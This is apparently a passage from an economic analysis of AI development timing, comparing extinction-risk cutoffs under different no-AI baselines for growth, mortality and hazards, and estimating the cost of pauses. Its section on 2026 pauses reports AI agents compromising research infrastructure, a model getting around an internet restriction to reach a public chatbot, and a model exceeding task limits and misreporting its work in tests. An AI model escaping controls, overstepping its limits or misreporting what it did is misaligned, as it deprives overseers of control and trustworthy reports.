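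Suppose instead that mortality would halve without AI, doubling life expectancy in a single step at some date. The future with AI is worth 458 years of today's consumption per person, because AI halves mortality at once. The baseline without AI is worth 325 years if the halving never comes, 388 if it comes after 30 years, and 438 if it comes immediately. The corresponding cutoffs for extinction risk are 29.0%, 15.3% and 4.3%. In the last case, AI's only benefit is faster growth.

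The assumption of fixed mortality matters even more for a patient planner. When AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, a lower discount rate reduces the extinction-risk cutoff, as greater wealth generally does. Jones found the reverse when AI also halves mortality. Lowering the rate of time preference minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45% then raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%. The cutoff rises because the effective discount rate falls almost to zero with AI but stays half a percentage point higher without it, which makes the future with AI worth 11 times the baseline.

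The next table repeats his calculation with the halving arriving in the baseline at different dates.

| When mortality halves without AI | Cutoff, standard discounting | Cutoff, low discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| After 100 years | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| After 30 years | 16.9% | 14.1% |
| At once | 6.1% | 0.3% |

If medicine without AI is only 30 years behind medicine with it, greater patience again lowers the cutoff. The 91.2% figure depends on AI's medical advantage being permanent, but a civilisation with centuries of research ahead of it would very likely find the same treatments eventually.

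### What life expectancy records suggest

*Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) found that the highest national female life expectancy had risen by almost three months a year for 160 years, repeatedly passing the limits experts had announced.

More recent studies find a slowdown. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, Olshansky and colleagues (2024) examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and found that improvements had slowed overall. They concluded that survival to age 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men this century unless medicine can markedly slow biological ageing.

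Gains in life expectancy have slowed in rich countries partly because these countries have already prevented most early deaths, so further gains have to come from the old. Saving a baby adds about 80 years of life, while curing an 85-year-old of heart disease may add only a few, because another disease of old age soon follows.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Cohort Mortality Forecasts Indicate Signs of Deceleration in Life Expectancy Gains*, published in PNAS. They grouped people in 23 rich countries by year of birth and used several methods to forecast the mortality of those still alive. Between the cohorts of 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, they forecast gains of about two and a half to three and a half months. More than half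 of the slowdown comes from smaller improvements in survival before the age of five, when deaths had already become rare. No cohort is forecast to reach an average lifespan of 100 years.

These forecasts extend existing trends, so they can't account for a new kind of treatment. But neither study found signs that one had already begun to affect death rates.

The United Nations' 2024 projections also show modest gains, with world life expectancy rising from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054, or about 1.4 years per decade. The table adds this and other rates of improvement to the reference case, where life expectancy starts at 100 years, and keeps the assumption that AI immediately doubles it.

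| Gain in life expectancy per decade without AI | Basis | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Jones | 29.0% |
| 1.4 years | UN projection to 2054 | 26.6% |
| 2.5 years | Leading country since 1840 | 24.6% |
| 4.6 years | Rich-country cohorts born 1900–1938 | About 21% |

At 2.5 years per decade, life expectancy would take 400 years to rise from 100 to 200, and discounting would remove almost all the value of a gain that far away. Whether progress is slowing therefore matters less than one might expect. Jones's fixed death rate is a tolerable approximation if medicine continues to improve as before, but not if research without AI produces a treatment for ageing.

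### Trials of treatments for ageing

Several drugs have extended the lives of mice, but there is little evidence from humans. Rapamycin has the strongest support in mice, and PEARL, one of the longer trials of the drug, reported its results in 2025. Just over 100 healthy adults took low weekly doses of rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug did not significantly reduce abdominal fat, the main outcome, but women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain. The trial was too small and short to detect an effect on survival.

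The proposed TAME trial would test metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, in about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 over roughly six years, to see whether it delays several diseases of old age together. Its organisers discussed the design with US regulators in 2015 and were still seeking funding a decade later. Metformin is off patent, so no company would earn much from a positive result.

A more ambitious approach, partial reprogramming, tries to return old cells to a younger state. In January 2026, Life Biosciences announced that US regulators had cleared it to begin a first human trial, in people with diseases of the optic nerve. Success would be an important step, but repairing one tissue in the eye would be a much smaller achievement than halving anyone's chance of death.

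Nobody can reliably predict from this record when, if ever, there will be a treatment for ageing. Without AI, life expectancy looks very unlikely to double within ten years, because even if a suitable drug already existed, researchers would need years to show that it extends life. A doubling within 50 or 100 years is much harder to rule out, since the field is young and has had little money for large trials.

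### Decades of medicine in a few years

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He thinks this could double the human lifespan.

Amodei's prediction is an argument for AI, but it also implies a baseline without AI. If AI compresses a century of medical progress into a decade, the same progress would take about a century without it. If that progress doubles life expectancy, the cutoff is 17.8% when AI shortens the wait from 50 years to 5, and 22.0% when AI shortens it from 100 years to 10. Both are well below 29.0%, even though Amodei is very optimistic about AI.

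Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach enough people to affect global death rates. More capable AI might design better treatments and predict which ones will work, but doctors would still have to observe patients long enough to learn whether the treatments were safe. A very effective treatment would need a smaller trial, which could shorten the delay.

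In the table, AI raises growth to 10% immediately, but its effect on mortality may come later.

| When AI halves mortality | Halving after 30 years without AI | After 50 years | After 100 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 15.3% | 19.8% | 25.6% | 29.0% |
| After 10 years | 11.2% | 15.9% | 22.0% | 25.6% |
| After 20 years | 7.6% | 12.5% | 18.8% | 22.6% |

The highest value in the table comes from assuming that AI will transform medicine immediately and that ordinary research will achieve nothing. Assuming a delay of 20 years with AI and 50 years without it gives less than half that value.

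All these cutoffs assume that AI only delivers the same medical advances sooner. Ordinary progress could instead continue with or without AI, with AI's contribution added to it. If the death rate halves after 30 years in both cases, and AI adds a further halving from the start, the cutoff is 25.0% instead of 15.3%. EPA's rule that baseline conditions should carry over unless the policy changes them seems to favour this version. But a treatment for ageing can be discovered only once, so at least some of AI's discoveries would replace later human ones.

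### If death rates change before AI is launched

Bostrom's main timing models also keep the death rate constant at one person in 40 per year until launch. He then tests what happens if the rate changes once AGI is available but not yet deployed. The table gives the best length of pause in his scenario where AGI is available today and safety work advances quickly at first, then slows. Risk is the chance of catastrophe at the start of the pause.

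| Yearly death rate during the pause | Discount rate | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 40 | 3% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Falls to 1 in 1,400 | 3% | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| Falls to 1 in 1,400 | 1.5% | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |
| Doubles to 1 in 20 | 3% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

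Bostrom expects a death rate of 1 in 1,400 from successful superintelligence, so in the second and third rows AI no longer extends anyone's life. The pauses still end because he assumes that AI would also make life better and that people discount the future. He calls the increase in the second row not dramatic, and attributes this partly to quick early progress in safety. That is fair at a 20% risk, where the best pause doesn't change, but at an 80% risk the best pause nearly triples.

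Merely expecting a medical breakthrough can justify a longer wait. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year delay than would die during a ten-year delay at today's death rate. At the current rate he assumes, about 71% of people would die during a 50-year wait, compared with about 21% if the rate fell to a tenth of that after five years.

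He thinks a sudden change around the arrival of AGI is more likely to raise the death rate than to lower it, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials, while new weapons or a war would not. This is plausible over a pause of a year or two. Over several decades, new treatments have time to reach patients, and Bostrom himself considers medical breakthroughs without AGI more plausible if AGI is a long way off.

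### How likely is a breakthrough without superintelligence?

A commenter on the web version of Bostrom's paper objected that it shows how a fall in mortality would change the best launch date but doesn't address how likely such a fall is over the next 20 to 40 years. The commenter pointed out that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail but treats the main alternative way of saving lives as a sensitivity test. His central tables therefore imply that the chance of such a fall is almost zero.

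Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would make a later launch better for people now alive, but he gave no probability for it. He added that technical progress had been slow so far, and that even a successful treatment might be too expensive to have much effect worldwide. These are reasonable grounds for a low probability, but even a low probability matters, so the objection stands until someone estimates it.

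Suppose that without AI, medicine might reach Bostrom's annual death rate of 1 in 1,400 after 30 years. A person with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years has a 47% chance of surviving those 30 years. If the breakthrough were certain, that person's life expectancy without AI would rise to about 680 years, and the go/no-go cutoff would fall from 97% to 51%. The cutoff would be 74% if the breakthrough had a 50% chance of happening, and 93% if it had a 10% chance.

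Medical progress without AI hardly affects the extinction-risk cutoff if AI would nearly abolish ageing, but lowers it substantially if AI would extend life only modestly. Each year added to life expectancy without AI lowers the cutoff by one year divided by life expectancy with AI. If life expectancy with AI is 1,400 years, raising the baseline from 40 years to 60 lowers the cutoff only from 97% to 96%. If it is just 60 years, raising the baseline from 40 years to 50 halves the cutoff from 33% to about 17%, and raising it to 60 reduces the cutoff to zero.

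Even ordinary medical progress can change the best date to launch AI considerably. Bostrom's timing rule compares the yearly death rate with the pace of safety research, so the baseline matters even if AI offers 1,400 years of life. If the risk from launching falls by 10% a year, raising life expectancy without AI from 40 years to 60 lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 19% to 13%. The best wait grows from 9.4 years to 12.7 if the starting risk is 50%, and from eight months to four years if it is 20%.

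A future medical breakthrough would also affect older and younger people differently. Suppose ordinary medicine were certain to reduce the annual risk of death to 1 in 1,400 in 30 years. Someone with ten years left would have only a 5% chance of living long enough to benefit, and would gain life expectancy from an immediate AI launch if the extinction risk were below 94%. Someone with 60 years left would have a 61% chance of living long enough, and would gain from an immediate launch only if the risk were below 38%.

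## What continues when AI is slowed

The earlier estimate that a ten-year delay loses 1.6% of the value of safe AI assumes that AI adds nothing more to growth during the delay. In a real pause, people could probably still find new uses for existing AI, and research might slow rather than stop. In the reference case, the loss is 1.5% if existing systems keep spreading for those ten years, and 0.7% if the best systems improve at half speed. The pauses at AI companies in 2026 mostly resembled the half-speed case.

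### Three slower paths

Let c(t) be consumption per person after t years, relative to today. In the reference case, AI proceeds at full speed and consumption grows by 10% a year, so c(t) = e^(0.10t). A slowdown could replace that path with any of three others.

- *Frozen capability:* neither the best systems nor their use advances. Only ordinary growth remains, so c(t) = e^(0.02t).
- *Continued diffusion:* the best systems stop improving, but existing ones spread through the economy. If this adds x to yearly growth while it lasts, c(t) = e^((0.02 + x)t).
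- *Delayed frontier:* the best systems keep improving but reach each level later. If they improve at a fraction s of full speed, and AI's extra growth of 8 points shrinks in proportion, c(t) = e^((0.02 + 0.08s)t).

The table compares ten years on each path, followed by 10% growth. It assumes that diffusion adds half a percentage point to growth, that a delayed frontier advances at half speed, and that AI is safe in every row.

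| Path for the first ten years | Yearly growth | Consumption after 10 years | Consumption after 20 years | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10% | 2.7 | 7.4 | None |
| Delayed frontier | 6% | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| Continued diffusion | 2.5% | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.5% |
| Frozen capability | 2% | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.6% |

The losses from a "ten-year pause" are therefore quite different depending on what continues during it. With a delayed frontier, where progress runs at half speed, a system due in year five arrives in year ten, so the world ends the decade five years behind. On the other two paths it ends ten years behind, though people are about 5% richer by then with continued diffusion than with frozen capability.

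The half-speed row is probably too favourable to slow progress. It assumes that each improvement in AI brings its share of growth straight away. If most of the growth comes only once AI can do nearly all human work, a slow frontier would produce little more growth than a frozen one until it reached that level.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models something close to the delayed frontier. A regulator caps how far a technology can scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. If the technology is good, each period's benefit depends on the level it has reached, so waiting postpones the benefit. Because the cap responds to evidence, nobody knows at the start how long the delay will last.

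The "level" of AI in these models can mean either development or deployment. A model with only one level can't represent continued diffusion, because that takes one number for what the best systems can do and another for how widely people use them.

### How far use trails capability

Continued diffusion matters only if wider use of existing systems would still bring large benefits. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms that said they used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to only 9.7% by August 2025, although the best systems improved greatly over that period. The bureau later switched to a broader question about use in any part of the business, which gives a higher share but still a minority of firms. These figures don't measure how intensively firms use AI, so a firm that has tried it on one task counts the same as one that has reorganised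 around it.

AI use has lagged even among people with the best access to it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. Better agents explain some of the increase, and different kinds of work must explain some of the gap between users. Still, such a large gap inside one organisation suggests that many people haven't yet found all the uses of tools they already have.

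The same data show why diffusion takes time. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Firms have to learn which tasks to hand over to agents and how to check the results, and they can keep learning this even if the best systems stop improving.

### What existing systems could add to growth

Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of more than 20, mostly because economists disagree about how many tasks AI will take on. Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest in 2024. He estimated that AI could affect about a fifth of the tasks in the US economy, that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for just under a quarter of those within ten years, and that costs would fall by about 14% on the tasks where they used it. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66%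 over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

Economists at the OECD expected AI to affect more tasks and be adopted faster. In 2024 they estimated that it would add 0.4 to 0.9 points a year to growth in output per worker over ten years. In 2025 they put the range at 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries with many jobs suited to AI, such as the United States. Later that year, Anthropic reached 1.8 points by estimating how much time its Claude models saved in 100,000 conversations and assuming that the whole economy would adopt models of that generation within a decade.

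Anthropic's estimate best fits continued diffusion, because it assumes the models stay the same while their use spreads. It is probably too high, since it leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work after a conversation ends, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in a large number. Acemoglu's estimate is now probably too low for existing systems, because he relied on experiments with much weaker ones.

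The next table adds some of these estimates to ordinary growth for ten years, after which growth returns to 2%. It compares the go and no-go choices when society keeps existing AI either way.

| Source of the estimate | Growth added each year | Cutoff in the reference case |
|---|---|---|
| No further gains | None | 4.9% |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points | 4.8% |
| CBO, 2026 | 0.1 points | 4.8% |
| Illustration | 0.5 points | 4.6% |
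| OECD, top of the 2024 range | 0.9 points | 4.4% |
| OECD, top of the 2025 range | 1.3 points | 4.1% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 1.8 points | 3.9% |

With half a percentage point of extra growth, the baseline rises from 325 to 326 years of consumption per person, and the cutoff falls only from 4.9% to 4.6%. The effect is small because the extra growth stops after ten years, leaving people 5% richer than otherwise. If existing systems could add half a point forever, the cutoff would be 4.1%, but a fixed set of tools eventually runs out of new users and uses.

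Even Anthropic's figure lowers the cutoff by only one percentage point, so a modeller can ignore the growth gains from existing AI without making a large mistake. Anyone who includes them should first check whether the growth forecast already contains them, as CBO's does.

### Medicine from existing systems

AI already helps researchers find drugs, mostly in the early stages. Scientists have free access to more than 200 million protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, which the company reported in 2025, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by about 20 millilitres on a placebo. This is encouraging, but the trial was far too small and short to show whether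 the drug helps people live longer.

A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues covered more drugs and found that 80–90% of the molecules discovered with AI passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. Only about 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and that is close to the industry average. The samples were small, but AI so far seems better at designing safe molecules than at working out which ones will cure a disease.

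Pausing the training of new systems would not stop any of this work. Trials of drugs already in development would go ahead even if AI capabilities were frozen, and if diffusion continued, more laboratories would adopt existing AI tools. Anthropic, for example, has offered 10,000 scientists free initial access to Claude.

Medical gains could easily matter more than the extra growth. If existing AI systems immediately raised life expectancy in the reference case from 100 years to 101, that would add 1.7 years of consumption per person to the baseline, compared with 1.0 from an extra half a percentage point of growth for ten years.

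The cutoff would stay at 4.9%, however, because people would also have these drugs in the future with advanced AI. The extra growth did lower the cutoff, because Jones's 10% is total growth with AI and already includes whatever existing systems contribute. Medical gains from existing systems lower the cutoff only if they would otherwise be counted as benefits of advanced AI. If advanced AI would halve the death rate at once, and ordinary medicine would take 50 years, the cutoff is 19.8%. If existing systems shortened the 50 years to 40, the cutoff would fall to 17.7%. This drop is about seven times the one from the extra growth, but there is no sign yet that existing systems can speed up the treatment of ageing by a decade.

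### What stopped in 2026

AI companies paused parts of their work several times in 2026, usually after their systems broke out of test environments. These pauses show which activities a company stops first.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives scores. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Other research and work on products for customers also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

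After OpenAI imposed stricter security on Astra, then its most advanced upcoming model, on 7 August, much of the computing power moved to other projects. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but a 17.2% rise for other models offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI treats this as a sign that researchers switched to other models. A modeller who assumed that all research stopped would have greatly overstated the pause.

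*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two slowdowns at Anthropic. In April, the company froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month so that staff could find and repair faulty ones. It also began a separate security drive that month, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. New features help people put a model to use, so this drive probably slowed diffusion as well as research. After incidents that came to light in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

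OpenAI's second pause was broader but shorter. On 20 September a research model got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company then halted training, evaluations and tool use for its most powerful models. Training and internal use restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The word "internal" suggests customers kept access throughout.

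OpenAI announced on 23 October that it was restarting training. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains that the company's most advanced models now train without live internet access and practise on stored copies of web pages instead. More interruptions seem likely. The day before the announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

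OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model exceeded the limits of its tasks and sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Work on the underlying model continues and may contribute to later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The public will get the improvements later, while the company's own research keeps advancing.

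| Case | What stopped | What went on | Closest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to training tasks; most new product features | Repairs to training tasks; security work | Delayed frontier, with slower diffusion |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models; its largest planned run | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Delayed frontier |
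| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training tasks; some cybersecurity tests | Other training | Delayed frontier |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Probably customer products | Continued diffusion, for 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Work on the underlying model | Delayed frontier for the public |

None of these cases resembles frozen capability, which the usual ten-year calculation assumes. The closest was in June, when Anthropic suspended its latest models altogether. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that the company had opened its Mythos model to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. For customers who had begun to rely on those models, the suspension was worse than frozen capability, which lets people keep what they already use.

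The 2026 cases are weak evidence about a long pause because they lasted weeks and a pause at one company leaves its rivals free to continue. Even if all AI progress stopped for two weeks, the loss in the reference case would be only about nine days of today's consumption per person. During a ten-year pause, investors might stop paying for data centres that could never run a better model, and companies might withdraw older systems. Diffusion would then slow too.

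### Catching up after a pause

A pause can delay later systems by less than its own length, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates this effect for the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at almost everything. He takes the length of that period, 18 months at full speed, from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

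In his scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with its square root. Computing power therefore quadruples in a year, which doubles the speed of research. If a company pauses for D months at the start of the period and then resumes with its usual share of computing power for research, a milestone originally due in month t is late by

(1/k) × ln[1 + (e^(kD) − 1) × e^(−kt)] months,

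where k is 0.058, the monthly growth in research speed that comes from computing power alone.

For a 12-month pause, e^(kD) is 2. The last milestone was due in month 18, so e^(−kt) is 0.354, and the delay is ln(1.354) ÷ 0.058, or 5.2 months. The company still has to do all the research it skipped, but research was slow in those first 12 months, and by the end of the period the company can do the same amount in 5.2 months.

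After a year's wait, a company could catch up, or it could follow its original path exactly one year late. The second option would take an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the company could use the extra for safety research or for customers. Gan also considers a rule that never stops research but limits it to 7.7% of computing power. The table applies his formulas to all three approaches.

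| Milestone due at full speed | 12-month pause, then catching up | 12-month pause, then the original pace | Research limited to 7.7% throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 9.3 months late | 12 months late | 6.5 months late |
| Month 12 | 7.0 months late | 12 months late | 9.9 months late |
| Month 18 | 5.2 months late | 12 months late | 12.0 months late |

A pause followed by catching up delays the early milestones most, while a permanent limit on research delays the later ones most. The difference matters if the largest benefits come from the most capable systems. Treating a one-year pause as a one-year delay would then overstate the loss by more than a factor of two.

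The size of the effect depends on how fast computing power grows. The last milestone would be 7.6 months late if computing power doubled every 12 months, and 12 months late if it didn't grow at all during the pause. New safeguards can also use up some of the gain. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If safeguards permanently took a fifth of the computing power for research, the delay in Gan's scenario would grow from 5.2 months to 6.2.

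Catching up does little to shorten a long delay. A company can't finish the work before it restarts, however much computing power it has accumulated, so it can make up at most the 18 months the work would have taken at full speed. By the same formula, a ten-year pause would delay the last milestone by about eight and a half years, and the value given up in the reference case would fall only from 1.6% to 1.4%. Even that small reduction assumes that computing power grows a millionfold during the pause, which is hard to believe.

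Customers' losses from a pause depend on who gets the computing power. In one version, customers get all of it, up from the usual 45%. Gan measures the value of a month's service as the square root of quality times computing power. On this measure, customers would receive about 28% more value during the 12-month pause than at full speed, because the extra computing power outweighs the improvements they miss. They would lose out in the second year, when better models would have arrived. If the company then caught up, customers would receive about a quarter less value over two years, but only about 2% less over five.

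Customers can lose far more from safety research. In Gan's most cautious plan, a company spends a year on safety research alone and then gives customers nothing until it reaches the last milestone in month 30. Customers lose all service for two years and 13% of the service's value over five years.

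## Changing several baseline assumptions together

Published tests of these models mostly vary AI's effects and the planner's preferences, not the world without AI. In Jones's tables for his richer model, baseline growth is always 2% and baseline mortality always 1%. Growiec and Prettner call their results robust to a wide variety of parameter choices. Their tables combine four discount rates with five rates of AI growth, but they always set growth without AI at 1.75%. If several features of the baseline change together while AI's effects stay the same, the cutoff can be anywhere from about 4% to 35%.

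### One AI, three worlds without it

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and halves mortality to 0.5%, with γ at 2 and everything else as in the reference case. The effective discount rate with AI is 1.5%, and that future is worth 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458.0 years of today's consumption per person. The cutoff depends on the baseline the modeller compares this future with.

- **Jones's baseline.** Growth is 2%, mortality stays at 1%, and nothing else threatens extinction. The value is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458.0 = 29.0%.
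- **A poor and dangerous baseline.** Growth is 0.5%, mortality stays at 1%, and there is a background extinction hazard of 0.07% a year that only AI removes. The effective discount rate is 2.07% and the value is 7/0.0207 − 1/0.0257 = 299.3, so the cutoff is 34.7%.
- **A healthy baseline.** Growth is 2%, medicine halves mortality at once without AI's help, and there is no background hazard. The value is 7/0.015 − 1/0.035 = 438.1, so the cutoff is 4.3%.

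Jones published the 29.0%. The other combined results here are new arithmetic with his formula.

Assuming that the world without AI is poorer and more dangerous raises the cutoff by less than six percentage points, with slower growth accounting for a little over half of the increase. Assuming that this world gets the same medical advance as the world with AI lowers the cutoff by almost 25 points.

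The next table repeats the comparison for other values of γ and for the lower discount rate Jones also tried, where time preference minus births is −0.45%.

| Baseline | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 2, low discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and dangerous | 63.1% | 34.7% | 30.9% | 92.6% |
| Jones | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| Healthy | 40.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

When γ is close to 1, AI is worth a large risk even if medicine would advance just as far without it. At higher values of γ, the case for taking a large risk depends mostly on AI's medical advantage. For a patient planner, the cutoff is above 90% with that advantage and below 1% without it. Those figures come from the low-discounting column, which is an extreme case, but with time preference minus births at zero, the cutoff still ranges from 2.2% in the healthy baseline to 57.5% in the poor one.

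### Shared rates and differing rates

Deaths, births and extinction risk all enter the formula through the effective discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) extends a standard model of mortality to derive discounting from deaths and extinction risk together. Houlden adds that population growth caused by AI offsets extinction risk one for one, so an extra 1% of population growth a year would cancel a 1% yearly risk of extinction.

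When γ is 2 or more, the value of each future is roughly the ceiling on wellbeing divided by the effective discount rate. The cutoff is therefore roughly

the yearly rate that AI removes ÷ the baseline's effective discount rate.

For Jones's baseline, this gives 0.5 ÷ 2, or 25%, and faster growth accounts for the rest of the 29.0%. Every hazard counts in the denominator, but only those that AI removes also count in the numerator. A hazard that AI leaves in place therefore slightly reduces the benefit of longer lives.

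The table starts from Jones's baseline and adds 0.1 percentage points to the effective discount rate. The result would be the same whether the increase came from deaths, fewer births or an extinction hazard.

| Where the 0.1 points apply | Cutoff, standard discounting | Cutoff, low discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 29.0% | 91.2% |
| Both futures | 28.0% | 77.7% |
| Only without AI | 32.5% | 92.6% |
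| Only with AI | 24.2% | 73.5% |

With standard discounting, a hazard rate shared by both futures nearly cancels out, while one that differs between them moves the cutoff by several points. A shared rate does not cancel out for the patient planner, whose effective discount rate with AI is only 0.05%. Adding 0.1 points triples that rate and cuts the value of the future with AI by two-thirds. A modeller can ignore a small shared hazard only if it is small compared with the discount rate in both futures.

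Growth is another exception. Suppose ordinary growth is one percentage point faster with or without AI, making it 3% in the baseline and 11% with AI. In the reference case, the cutoff falls from 4.9% to 3.6%, almost as far as the 3.4% that results from raising baseline growth alone. This is because the extra point barely helps people with AI, who are already close to the ceiling, but helps people without AI substantially.

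### Why the assumptions come together

The same events drive several of the rates, so combining separate best estimates of each rate in the formula is unreliable.

Growth helps pay for medicine. Bostrom cites work by Robert Hall and Charles Jones on why richer societies devote a larger share of their income to health. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) cites evidence from a 2016 paper by Jones that health's share of both total spending and research has risen. An assumption of 2% growth for a century is therefore partly an assumption about medicine.

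Clancy builds his model around the link between the benefits of science and its dangers. Faster science raises incomes and improves health sooner, but it also lets small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". That is too strong for a baseline covering only a few years, and Clancy himself thinks delaying only the dangerous technologies by several years could be valuable. Over a century, though, it would be odd to assume that researchers find every cure without also developing new weapons.

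Forecasters seem to agree that this danger will grow. Clancy reproduces estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of the chance that a pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median is 0.25% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050, which implies that the yearly risk roughly doubles after 2030. Their estimates for natural pathogens imply that the yearly risk hardly changes.

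Greater wealth has the opposite effect, since richer people spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that even the expectation of faster growth can lower today's hazard, because a more valuable future is worth more effort to protect. People in a stagnant world would invent fewer new weapons but would also have less reason to guard against the old ones. Nobody has settled which effect is stronger, so the modeller has to make an assumption and justify it.

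A shrinking population supplies fewer researchers, but in the theoretical model of *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), output can still rise as the population falls if research is productive enough. A modeller who combines a falling population with 2% growth is therefore assuming that research is productive enough to sustain that growth, and should defend the assumption.

### Three baselines that hold together

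The three baselines below are illustrations, not forecasts. In each one, the rates follow from a single scenario for the pace of science.

In the *slow decline* scenario, birth rates fall, the population shrinks by 1% a year, and research slows with it. Growth is 0.5% and no treatment for ageing arrives. Few new dangers appear, so the hazard includes only Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, which total about 0.003% a year.

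*Steady progress.* Population is constant at first, and growth continues at 1.5%. Medicine halves the death rate after 100 years. The hazard is 0.07%, which follows from Ord's estimates for all causes except AI.

In the fast-science scenario, growth is 3% and medicine halves the death rate after 30 years. The same discoveries make engineered pandemics easier, and the hazard is 0.2% a year, about three times Ord's figure.

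In every case, AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate at once. Birth rates are the same with and without AI, and time preference is 2%.

| Baseline | Value without AI | Cutoff if AI leaves the hazard in place | Cutoff if AI removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline | 205 | 24.7% | 24.8% |
| Steady progress | 324 | 26.0% | 29.3% |
| Fast science | 347 | 14.0% | 24.3% |

These cutoffs cover a narrower range than the 4% to 35% at the start, because good and bad news partly offset each other. The healthy baseline's 4.3% cutoff assumed an immediate medical revolution with no new dangers. The poor baseline's 34.7% cutoff depended partly on a hazard that comes mostly from technologies still in development, which a stagnant world would develop more slowly. With the smaller hazard of 0.003%, the poor baseline's cutoff would be 32.4%.

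Slow decline lowers the cutoff further, to 24.8%, because it also counts the people who are never born. A shrinking population raises the effective discount rate in both futures, so longer lives are worth less to the planner. A modeller who used population decline to justify slow growth but left it out of the discount rate would overstate the cutoff by almost eight points. Even 24.8% is probably a little high, since growth would fall to 0.5% gradually rather than start there.

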